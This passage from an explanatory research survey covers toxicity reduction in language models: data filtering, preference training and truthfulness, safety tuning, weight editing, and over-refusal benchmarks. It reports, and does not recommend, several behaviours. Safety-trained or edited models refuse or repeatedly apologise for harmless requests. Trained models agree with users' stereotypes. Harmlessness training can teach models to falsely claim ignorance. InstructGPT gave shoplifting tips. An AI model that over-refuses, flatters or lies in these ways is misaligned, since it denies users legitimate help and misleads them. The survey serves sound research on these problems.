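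The toxicity figures also need to be read with care, because the same classifier, Detoxify, helped choose the rewrites and graded the finished models. A rewrite that preserves the meaning of a hateful claim may also preserve the hatred in polite words, and ToxiGen found that classifiers are likely to miss that kind of text.

Most importantly, the four models had already learned from unfiltered web text before being fine-tuned on the rewritten sentences, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model trained only on rewritten text. The BabyLM experiment did test that, but with a far simpler model.

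### Would larger models need the toxic text?

All of these models are small by current standards. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives some reason to think that size changes the answer, although it studied filters for quality rather than toxicity. The researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with and without filtering. To find the best performance each collection could produce, they trained the models on the same text many times.

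Mohri and colleagues found that small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on text from any of the five filters, one of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together. The researchers suggest that a large model has room to handle bad text separately, while in a small model it interferes with the rest.

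None of the five filters targets toxicity, and the experiments measured loss on clean text rather than what the models wrote, so they don't show that a large model can be trained on 4chan without becoming more toxic. The results do suggest that deleting text does more harm as compute becomes plentiful and text runs short. For all of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. Below that, they expect filtering for quality to remain worthwhile. A light toxicity filter that deletes 5% of documents also removes much less text than the filters they tested.

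Adding 4chan posts might instead help a larger model less. If toxicity gets entangled with other features because a small model has too few dimensions, a model with many more might represent it distinctly after seeing only a little toxic text. Li and colleagues say they haven't explored how the number of features, the size of the internal state and entanglement are related.

Small models also score so close to chance on these exams that a modest loss of knowledge would barely show. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. A score of 31% is what you'd expect from a model that can answer 8% of the questions and guesses on the rest. If filtering destroyed a tenth of that knowledge, the score would drop by only 0.6 points, which could easily be reported as no change. The same proportional loss would lower a score of 85% by six points, because a model with that score can answer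 about 80% of the questions without guessing. The flat MMLU scores in the 4chan experiment are therefore good evidence against a collapse, but they can't rule out a loss that would matter in a capable assistant.

No direct replication of the 4chan experiment seems to have appeared. Repeating it on a larger model, with harmless forum posts as a control, would show whether the benefit comes from the toxicity. Until then, a developer who adds toxic text is taking a risk that filtering avoids. Without steering, the 10% model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the clean one, and anyone who can download the weights can leave the steering out.

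## Does training on human preferences cut toxicity and raise truthfulness together?

Chatbot developers usually train a language model further on people's judgments of its answers. After this preference training, the best-known early assistants were more truthful than the raw models they started as, and some were also far less toxic. But when researchers repeated the training in stages on a widely used public dataset, truthfulness fell and toxicity hardly changed. The early assistants are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that a model can become less toxic without getting worse.

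### How preference training works

The process usually begins with a *supervised step*, which is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. It makes every word of each example more probable, including any mistakes or rudeness. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

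Only the difference between the scores matters. If A is mildly insulting and B is vicious, A should get the higher score.

Reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, then adjusts the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A model trained on the reward alone can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

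objective = reward − β × ln[ P(answer, trained model) ÷ P(answer, starting model) ]

With β at 0.02, the reward for an answer that has become ten times as probable as before falls by about 0.05. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

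The supervised step trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, while PPO and DPO push it away from answers like the rejected ones. If the preferred answers are somewhat toxic and the rejected ones are worse, the supervised step can raise toxicity and PPO or DPO can then lower it.

### InstructGPT became more truthful and stayed about as toxic

Ouyang and colleagues applied this recipe to GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The table gives automatic scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. Toxicity is the average Perspective score on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and trained judge models graded the TruthfulQA answers:

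| Model | Toxicity, no instruction | Toxicity, told to be respectful | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Supervised step only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.228 | 0.205 | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT (also retrained on ordinary text) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 71.2% | 68.9% |

InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more than twice as often as GPT-3, but it was just as toxic when the prompt gave no special instruction. Lower toxicity therefore can't have caused the gain in truthfulness. The paper's headline figure of about 25% fewer toxic outputs applies only when the prompt asks for a respectful answer. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's toxicity was 0.400, well above GPT-3's 0.285. InstructGPT was better at following instructions, which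 made it more polite or more offensive depending on the request.

The supervised step raised the truthful score by 23 points but the combined score by only two, so most of its gain came from answers that were truthful but uninformative. After reinforcement learning, nearly all the truthful answers were also informative. The judge models may overrate long answers, but human graders also found an improvement, which Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

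Reinforcement learning did make the model worse at several standard language tasks. The scores below are for prompts that included worked examples, and higher is better:

| Task | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
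| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates on text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight passages for every reinforcement-learning example. With worked examples in the prompt, this recovered most of what the model had lost. Without worked examples, the DROP score had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. The contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty instead did not eliminate the losses on a smaller model, even at 100 times the usual β.

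Forgetting is the most likely cause, because training on ordinary text restored so much of the lost performance. Without a special instruction, the models' toxicity stayed between 0.228 and 0.234, so this "alignment tax" on reading and translation didn't come from making their language less toxic.

### Llama 2-Chat improved on both

Toxicity did fall in Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which went through supervised and preference training for both helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen and the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, before and after:

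| Parameters | Toxic outputs | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.3% → 0.00% | 33.3% → 57.0% |
| 13 billion | 26.1% → 0.00% | 41.9% → 62.2% |
| 34 billion | 21.2% → 0.02% | 43.5% → 67.2% |
| 70 billion | 24.6% → 0.01% | 50.2% → 64.1% |

A model that scores zero on ToxiGen can still be toxic. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) used a different test, with prompts meant to provoke, and found that the 70-billion-parameter chat model had the lowest overall toxicity of the models compared but still scored 17.9. The fall in toxicity is nonetheless large, and truthfulness rises by between 14 and 24 points. A model can at least become much less toxic and much more truthful in the same course of training.

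This doesn't show that removing the toxicity had no downside, because the training also taught the models to answer questions. A raw model only continues text. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it wrote more questions. InstructGPT gave shoplifting tips, which the researchers attributed to prioritising helpfulness in the training data. Learning to answer questions would raise a model's truthful and informative score even if training did nothing about harmful content, and it could hide a drop caused by the safety part of the training.

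Meta came closer to separating the two. Its researchers trained six models on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Wrongful refusals became more frequent but affected only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, not TruthfulQA, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the training made Llama 2-Chat more truthful. Meta's researchers suspect that helpfulness held up because they already had plenty of helpfulness data, so a developer with a ninth as much might see a different result.

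They had also deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly so the model could learn to recognise hate speech. They report that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, which fits the results of the 4chan experiment.

### An experiment in which truthfulness fell

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured the effects of each training stage separately. They started with raw versions of Llama-7B and three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). For training data, they used about 100,000 pairs of answers from the helpful-and-harmless dataset that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They first put each model through supervised training on the preferred answers, then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models at every stage.

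The toxicity test used about 1,200 incomplete sentences that tend to draw out toxic continuations, with five continuations generated for each. Expected maximum toxicity rose slightly after the supervised step and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same for harmless sentences and for instructions telling the model to be rude.

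To test truthfulness, the researchers showed the models each TruthfulQA question with its four or five options and asked them to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both algorithms, and most of the drop occurred during the supervised step.

The models didn't become less toxic on this test, so reduced toxicity can't explain why they became less truthful. The experiment does show that training on a particular set of preferences, meant to make assistants helpful and harmless, can lower a truthfulness score without reducing toxicity.

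The 25% fall in truthfulness is almost certainly relative, not 25 percentage points. The paper also claims a 31% improvement on an ethics test, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The average drop is 17.5 points, which is 31% of 56.8. If the truthfulness figure was calculated the same way, a model that answered 38% of the questions correctly before training would answer 28.5% correctly afterward.

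That is still a serious loss, because guessing among four or five options gets 20–25%. The model started 13 to 18 points above chance and ended 3.5 to 8.5 points above it, so it lost between half and three quarters of its advantage over guessing. But these models had little accuracy to lose, so a fall from 38% is weaker evidence about an assistant that starts at 80%.

The 2024 version of *More RLHF, More Trust?*, which had a partly different set-up, gives the actual scores. These are for its two largest models:

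| Model and training | Expected maximum toxicity | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, raw | 0.480 | 36.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B, supervised | 0.495 | 13.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B, PPO | 0.618 | 10.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 0.396 | 34.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B, raw | 0.506 | 37.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B, supervised | 0.541 | 25.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B, PPO | 0.597 | 24.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B, DPO | 0.497 | 30.5% |

There is no sign here of a trade-off between low toxicity and truthfulness. At both sizes, DPO produced the least toxic and most truthful of the trained models, and PPO the most toxic and least truthful. Three methods at two sizes can't establish a general rule, and the increase in toxicity under PPO became negligible in the published version.

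Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a failure to follow the answer format rather than a loss of truthfulness. Two of the scores for Pythia-2.8B are well below chance, so the model either favored the myths or had stopped repeating one of the options as instructed. The smallest models in the 2024 version, with 70 and 160 million parameters, scored 0% after the supervised step, which is hard to explain except by a failure to follow the format. The researchers later dropped models this small and found that the remaining ones repeated an option between 91.8% and 100% of the time, but they tested the raw models, before any of the training that might have changed this rate. One sample answer in the paper begins with the number of the correct option and continues with the wording of a false one.

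### Why the preferred answers were sometimes toxic

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju explain the flat toxicity by looking at the training data. Perspective gave the preferred answers an average toxicity of 0.13 and scored 5.7% of them above 0.5. The rejected answers averaged 0.18, with 8.6% above 0.5. The supervised step therefore trained the models to imitate several thousand toxic answers. PPO and DPO then pushed them towards the preferred answers, which were less toxic on average, and this roughly cancelled the effect.

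Such answers got into the dataset because of how Anthropic collected it. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into saying something harmful, then marked the more harmful of two replies. The other reply became the preferred answer, however bad it was.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the preferred conversations from the harmlessness part of the dataset, which makes up about 27% of the whole. They judged 43.7% of them harmful because the assistant had answered the provocative request or insulted a minority group. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or repeating it. The remaining 11.8% contained a reasoned refusal or a helpful explanation of the problem, as a developer would want. Only one person labelled each conversation,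 so the exact shares are uncertain, and they don't describe the rest of the dataset.

A model trained on such data can learn the failures along with the caution. Chehbouni and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 Large on only the helpful part of the data and another on the full dataset. On their safety test, the word "sorry" appeared in 0.1% of the first model's outputs and 20% of the second's, often in replies saying that the model hadn't understood.

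Anthropic's preference data also look poor by current standards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training assistants, compared preference datasets using its reward model. The model gave negative scores to both the preferred and the rejected answers in Anthropic's dataset, but high positive scores to both kinds of answer in a newer dataset from Chatbot Arena. The Arena answers were also by far the longest, so length may account for part of the gap.

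Researchers still train models on Anthropic's dataset, as in *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which proposes a more stable form of reinforcement learning. Pairing the same prompts with better answers may help. In *More is Less* (2025), models trained with DPO on 10,000 of the dataset's harmful prompts were significantly safer when trained on their own answers, ranked by a good reward model, than when trained on answers from other sources.

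The dataset has shaped what people believe about how much quality models lose when they are made safer. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite it and found that half mention a trade-off or tax, which the literature tends to treat as inevitable. Some of the loss in quality may come from training on bad answers.

### Why truthfulness can move either way

The content of the training examples probably matters most. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) tested supervised training alone, with no preference step, by fine-tuning the same raw LLaMA models on different instruction datasets. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

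| Training data | Toxic outputs (ToxiGen) | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| SuperNI | 77.3% | 26.2% |
| Dolly | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| Flan V2 | 61.4% | 33.4% |
| Worked reasoning examples | 43.9% | 35.5% |
| Open Assistant | 5.2% | 48.6% |

All five datasets improved both scores, by very different amounts, and the datasets that reduced toxicity most tended to raise truthfulness most. Open Assistant, a collection of conversations with an assistant, did best on both. The supervised step that lowered truthfulness in *More RLHF, More Trust?* is therefore not harmful in itself. (The toxicity figures can't be set beside Meta's, which give an older 13-billion-parameter Llama 23.1% on the same benchmark.)

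Imitation would explain both outcomes. A model fine-tuned on careful answers learns to give careful answers, while one fine-tuned on Anthropic's preferred replies learns from what an earlier language model wrote, whether or not it was careful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju give an example of a preference pair that could damage truthfulness: a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and the preferred reply says that there is a lot of candy.

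Preference training can also teach a model to agree with the user. The same researchers showed their models 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes and asked whether they agreed. The models agreed with fewer than 40% before training and more than 80% afterwards, and most of the increase again came from the supervised step. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness part of the data rewards agreeing with people.

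The ethics result supports a simpler version of this explanation. That test described 983 actions, all of them wrong, and asked whether each was wrong, so a model could improve by saying "yes" more often. A general lean towards "yes" would make a model look both more ethical and more prejudiced. It could also lower the model's score on TruthfulQA, where the questions are about misconceptions and the right reply is often "no". Nobody has tested this directly on these models, but it would be easy to check by rewording the questions so that "no" is the right answer to half of them.

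InstructGPT has a related weakness, which is that it can accept a false premise in a question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues think this happens because the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

Declining to answer can raise a model's truthfulness score in one study and lower it in another. When Ouyang and colleagues told the reinforcement-learning model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 87.9% of its answers were truthful but only 38.2% were both truthful and informative. On the multiple-choice version of the test used in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, a model that declines to pick an option gets the question wrong. The contrast between InstructGPT and the Pythia models is therefore less stark than it first appears.

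Some cautious answers are false. An assistant in the Anthropic data, asked about the best time to rob a convenience store, says it is "not familiar with stealing convenience store items", although the web text used to train language models includes plenty about shoplifting. Huang, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment*, argue that rewarding harmless replies encourages this sort of lie. They used interpretability tools to detect dishonesty inside models as they wrote harmless responses, and found that making the models more honest could make them harmful. If so, harmlessness training makes models less honest in a way that TruthfulQA would mostly not detect, because its questions are about myths rather than what the model can do.

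Forgetting is also a possible explanation for the Pythia models' results. Without a control group fine-tuned on neutral conversations, we can't tell how much of the 25% came from training on these particular preferences.

### Newer measurements

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 report both toxicity and truthfulness for the same checkpoints. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, but they tested methods for removing social bias, not preference training. They applied the methods to GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B and concluded that reducing toxicity consistently goes with lower truthfulness.

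Their results don't support this. The unmodified models had toxicity scores of only 0.002 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 22 modified models, only five were less toxic than the original, and none by more than 0.004. The paper's text mentions a reduction of 0.062 for Llama-2-7B, which is impossible from a starting point of 0.005.

The measures of truthfulness also contradict one another. After GPT-2 was trained with one method, its answers shared almost no wording with the reference answers (the overlap score fell from 0.42 to 0.04), and toxicity rose. Yet its multiple-choice score barely changed, and its score from a judge model rose from 35 to 57. The paper presents this as a truthfulness score, but the judge it links to is labeled as the informativeness judge. A method that damaged the answers this badly shouldn't have raised either kind of score. Korkmaz and colleagues report that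 their own method, which trains on good and bad examples together, reduces toxicity and improves faithfulness to the facts. That claim needs testing on models that are toxic enough to show a difference.

Finished assistants are seldom suitable for testing how reducing toxicity affects truthfulness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found fairly low toxicity in most models, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. Researchers would have to start from checkpoints saved before preference training and vary the safety data while holding the helpfulness data fixed, as Meta did.

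## Does a safer model still follow ordinary instructions?

Since Meta's experiment, two others have varied only the safety data and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval. In both, the safer models followed ordinary instructions about as well as the less safe ones.

Some safety-trained models refused harmless requests that contained alarming words, and one way of editing a model's weights ruined almost every answer while barely changing its exam scores. Most of these studies measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, not how toxic its language is, so they are better evidence about training a model to refuse than about making its language less toxic.

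### Win rates before and after safety training

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B on the same 20,000 general instructions plus 0 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which were refusals of harmful requests. The copy with no safety examples gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made the replies much less harmful, according to a reward model. The AlpacaEval win rate was 30.2% with no safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000. The researchers used only 300 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The rise is probably noise, and a real loss of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

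*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for training assistants and reports the effect of removing one part of the training data at a time. Without the safety examples, which teach the model to refuse harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, stayed at 12.4. The safety examples therefore made no visible difference to how well this model followed instructions. Removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, had a large effect, lowering the AlpacaEval 2 score to 7.5.

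Developers also add safety training to finished assistants, which can make the models lose earlier skills. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, compared six ways of doing this on four assistants. AlpacaEval win rates fell in all 24 cases, though by less than a point in seven.

Their own method, SafeSteer, first adds a refusal direction to the model's internal state to produce a "teacher" that refuses everything. It then finds the 50 tokens, such as "illegal" and "unethical", whose probabilities increase most from the original model to the teacher. Finally, it uses 100 harmful requests to train the original model to match the teacher's probabilities for only those tokens. This is meant to keep the probabilities of other tokens roughly the same.

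*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the effects of applying DPO to Llama-3-8B using either the safety labels or the helpfulness rankings of one dataset. Training on safety lowered the win rate from 96.2% to 93.6%, and training on helpfulness lowered it further, to 91.6%. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from further training on this dataset, whatever the goal. On Qwen2.5-7B, neither kind of training changed the win rate noticeably.

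The table gives results from all four papers. Unless it says otherwise, the safety column is the average share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, so lower is better:

| Model | Safety training | Change in safety | AlpacaEval win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2,000 safety examples added | Lower harmfulness scores | 30.2% → 33.0% | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety data included | Safety score 74.7 → 93.1 (higher is better) | 12.4% → 12.4% | *Tulu 3* |
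| Qwen3-4B | SafeSteer | 2.9% → 0.9% | 96.0% → 94.8% | Li, An and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeSteer | 4.6% → 1.5% | 96.0% → 94.0% | Li, An and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SafeSteer | 5.3% → 4.1% | 92.8% → 90.8% | Li, An and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | SafeSteer | 3.8% → 3.5% | 96.2% → 95.3% | Li, An and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, half safety and half helpfulness | 4.6% → 8.9% | 96.0% → 59.1% | Li, An and colleagues |
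| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, half safety and half helpfulness | 41.9% → 41.5% (SORRY-Bench only) | 94.4% → 93.6% | The NSPO paper |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, safety only | 34.2% → 14.8% (SORRY-Bench only) | 96.2% → 93.6% | The NSPO paper |

The papers use different reference answers, so only changes in win rate are comparable between them. Bianchi and colleagues compared their models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, while Li, An and colleagues used the much weaker Alpaca-7B, which a modern assistant beats almost every time. A weak opponent makes quality losses look small. When SafeSteer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 96% to 94%, the model's loss rate rose from 4% to 6%, a 50% increase. Against a stronger opponent, the win rate might have dropped by more than two points.

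Two papers apply nominally the same method, mixed DPO, to Qwen2.5-7B, but one reports a loss of 37 points and the other a loss of less than one. The untrained model scores about the same in both papers, so a difference between judges is unlikely to explain the gap. The training settings probably differed. The model that lost 37 points also became more likely to answer harmful requests. It is therefore hard to interpret a figure for how much DPO lowers a model's score without knowing how the model was trained.

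### Editing one layer of the model

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which uses two large matrices to transform each token's internal state separately. *Weight editing* changes a small part of the model, often only the second of these matrices in a single layer. It is fast and needs very few examples.

DINM, an editing method for detoxification, compares the model's internal states for a safe and an unsafe reply to the same harmful request and picks the layer where they differ most. It then trains that layer until the safe reply becomes more probable, with a constraint meant to preserve the model's general knowledge. Every request passes through the edited layer, so a change that makes the model apologise when asked about smuggling can also make it apologise when asked for a recipe.

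Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, noticed that the standard benchmark for such edits, SafeEdit, could miss this failure. It checked general ability with trivia questions and summaries but had no ordinary instructions. They added a measure that compares the edited model's answers to harmless requests with the original model's:

similarity score = average over harmless requests of Sim(edited model's answer, original model's answer)

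Here Sim is the similarity in meaning between the two answers, which a small language model estimates, and the score runs up to 100. Lu and colleagues also measured fluency from how often each short phrase occurs in an answer:

fluency = −(sum over phrases of P(phrase) × log₂ P(phrase))

If an answer is just one phrase repeated, P is 1 for that phrase and fluency is 0. If it contains eight different phrases equally often, fluency is 3. Higher scores mean more variety, though not necessarily better writing.

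These are the results for Llama-3-8B. Safety generalisation is the percentage of safe replies to harmful questions, averaged over tests that vary the question and the trick used to get an answer:

| Method | Safety generalisation | Similarity | Fluency | Trivia | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | – | 7.89 | 64.8 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-L) | 90.6 | 64.7 | 6.42 | 63.0 | 25.5 |
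| DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7 | 26.1 |
| ToxEdit without its router | 99.3 | 6.7 | 2.47 | 57.3 | 25.1 |

After DINM editing, the model's answers to harmless requests had almost nothing in common with the original ones. A developer who looked only at the safety, trivia and summary scores would miss this, because those scores show an almost perfectly safe model that lost two points on trivia. Fluency fell from 7.89, which corresponds to well over 200 different phrases, to 1.20, which corresponds to an answer that repeats two or three. When asked what food would suit a sick girlfriend, the edited model apologised again and again. The safety classifier counts repeated apologies as safe, so this failure doesn't lower the safety score of 99.4.

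It isn't clear why the trivia and summary scores held up. One possible reason is that the similarity test puts a safety instruction before each request, while Lu and colleagues ran the other two tests with a separate toolkit. If the edit's training also included that instruction, the edit might have tied refusal to it as well as to the harmful question. Lu and colleagues didn't test this. The damage also depended on the model, and DINM scored 13.6 for similarity on Llama-2-7B but 66.2 on Mistral-7B.

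### Sending only harmful requests through the edit

ToxEdit, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, keeps the original matrix and edits a copy. A simple linear classifier reads the model's internal state at the last token of the request and decides whether the request is harmful. It works best in the middle of the model, between layers 10 and 15. A router then chooses the matrix:

layer output = h × W if the request looks harmless

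layer output = h × W* if the request looks harmful

Here h is the state inside the feed-forward network, W is the original matrix and W* is the edited copy. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and edited the copy in ten steps to make safe replies to harmful requests more likely. Unlike DINM, the edit has no constraint to protect answers to harmless requests, because those requests aren't supposed to reach the edited copy.

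With the router, Llama-3-8B kept similarity at 95.4 and fluency slightly above the original. When the researchers removed the router and sent every request through the edited matrix, similarity fell to 6.7 and fluency to 2.47, and trivia accuracy dropped another five points. The edit itself is therefore about as destructive as DINM's, but the router preserves the model's ordinary answers by keeping ordinary requests out of the edited matrix.

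ToxEdit's performance therefore depends on its classifier. If an answer that takes the original path has a similarity of 100 and one that takes the edited path has about 7, a score of 95.4 means that the classifier sends roughly 5% of harmless requests down the edited path. The harmless requests in the test came from the same benchmark as those used to train the classifier, which makes them easier to classify. When Lu and colleagues trained it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from other sources, detoxification stayed near 100%, but similarity fell to about 65, close to the 64.7 scored by FT-L, the older method. By the same rough calculation, more than a third of the harmless requests would have taken the edited path.

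The similarity score also has a weakness, because it measures how much an answer changed rather than how good it is. An edited model would lose points for giving a better answer than the original, or an equally good one with a different list of soups. A very low score combined with low fluency is strong evidence of damage, but a score of 80 could mean the answers got better, got worse or stayed about as good. A win rate against the original model's answers would show which.

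### Teaching a model to rephrase

Refusing isn't the only alternative to writing something toxic. Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, trained models to make the same point politely, so that "The essay is total garbage" would become "The essay should be improved." For each harmless sentence, another language model wrote several polite paraphrases and several toxic ones with nearly the same meaning. Training then raised this score:

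score = sum of s(polite) ÷ [sum of s(polite) + α × sum of s(toxic)]

s(sentence) = e^(−|perplexity of the sentence − average perplexity of the polite ones|)

Suppose two polite paraphrases have perplexities of 9 and 11, which average 10, and a toxic paraphrase has a perplexity of 11. Each is 1 away from that average, so s is 0.37 for all three, and with α at 1 the score is 0.67. If training raises the toxic sentence's perplexity to 14, its s drops to 0.02 and the score rises to 0.98. The polite and toxic sentences differ in little besides rudeness, so training is less likely to make the model avoid the subject itself.

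This training lowered the share of toxic continuations from 33.1% to 4.3% when Mistral-7B continued hateful statements. DPO lowered it to 7.4% on the same model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed (7.20 to 7.27), and most exam scores moved by a point or less, although trivia accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. A variant trained only to make the toxic paraphrases less probable reached zero toxicity by writing strings of single characters.

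Klein and Nabi didn't test the model on ordinary instructions, though the ToxEdit results are a reason to do so. They also treated the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, and its toxicity fell from 26.9% to 2.8%. But the share of distinct words in its output fell from 0.18 to 0.09, which suggests more repetition. They report this version's exam results only after treatment, so we can't tell whether it lost knowledge.

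### Harmless requests that look dangerous

XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, alongside 200 prompts that a model should refuse. Some of the harmless prompts use a word with two meanings ("shoot a photo") or a figure of speech ("kill time"). Others have a harmless target ("kill weeds in my garden") or apply a prejudice to something absurd, such as asking why black olives are weaker than men. OR-Bench, a later test, has about 80,000 prompts, including roughly 1,000 hard ones. Its creators used language models to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones. This method produces far more examples than writing them by hand, but it relies on models to judge what is harmless.

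Bianchi and colleagues gave their models 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded over-cautiously to more than half of them. Its AlpacaEval score had, if anything, gone up, so a developer who relied on AlpacaEval would have missed the problem. The over-caution was also largely unnecessary, since 500 to 1,000 examples had been enough to make the model much safer. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Tulu 3* supports this explanation, reporting that such examples helped prevent over-refusal.

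Recent experiments have found very different amounts of over-refusal after safety training. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), fine-tuning on safe replies lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the Qwen2.5-7B assistant fully answered from 94.4% to 81.6%. The share fell from 96.4% to 80.0% for the 14-billion-parameter version and from 92.0% to 73.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), the smaller Qwen2.5-3B fully answered only 24.0% after plain safety fine-tuning and 35.6% after the paper's own method. By contrast, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters refused between 0% and 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts after safety training with DPO.

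The results differ partly because the papers use different measures. *PolicyAlign* and *Beyond Refusal Patterns* report full compliance, so a reply that answers half the question counts against the model, whereas *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports a refusal rate. But this difference can't explain a drop within one paper, where the same judge scored both versions of a model.

*SafeEvo* (2026) varied both the type of training and how much of the model it could change. The researchers first searched for a "refusal circuit", a small part of the network that produces refusals when the rest is switched off and without which the model stops refusing. It contained less than 1% of the parameters. They then compared ordinary safety training, which can affect the whole model, with training confined to the circuit. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

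| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmful answers on XSTest | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 64.5% | 0.8% |
| Refusal examples, whole model | 17.0% | 50.5% | 18.8% |
| Refusal examples, circuit only | 5.7% | 62.0% | 1.6% |
| DPO, whole model | 17.0% | 53.0% | 2.8% |
| DPO, circuit only | 0.6% | 48.5% | 3.2% |

Training a model to imitate refusals caused far more over-refusal than DPO did at the same level of safety on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. That doesn't hold for every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, whole-model DPO raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 34.8%.

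Training only the circuit on refusal examples gave excellent results on HarmBench and the harmless XSTest prompts, but the model still gave harmful answers to 62.0% of the XSTest prompts it should have refused, hardly fewer than before. It had apparently learned to refuse blatant requests but not subtler ones, which would keep over-refusal low without teaching the model to distinguish harmful XSTest prompts from harmless ones. Circuit-only DPO did better, with fewer harmful answers on both tests and only 3.2% over-refusal.

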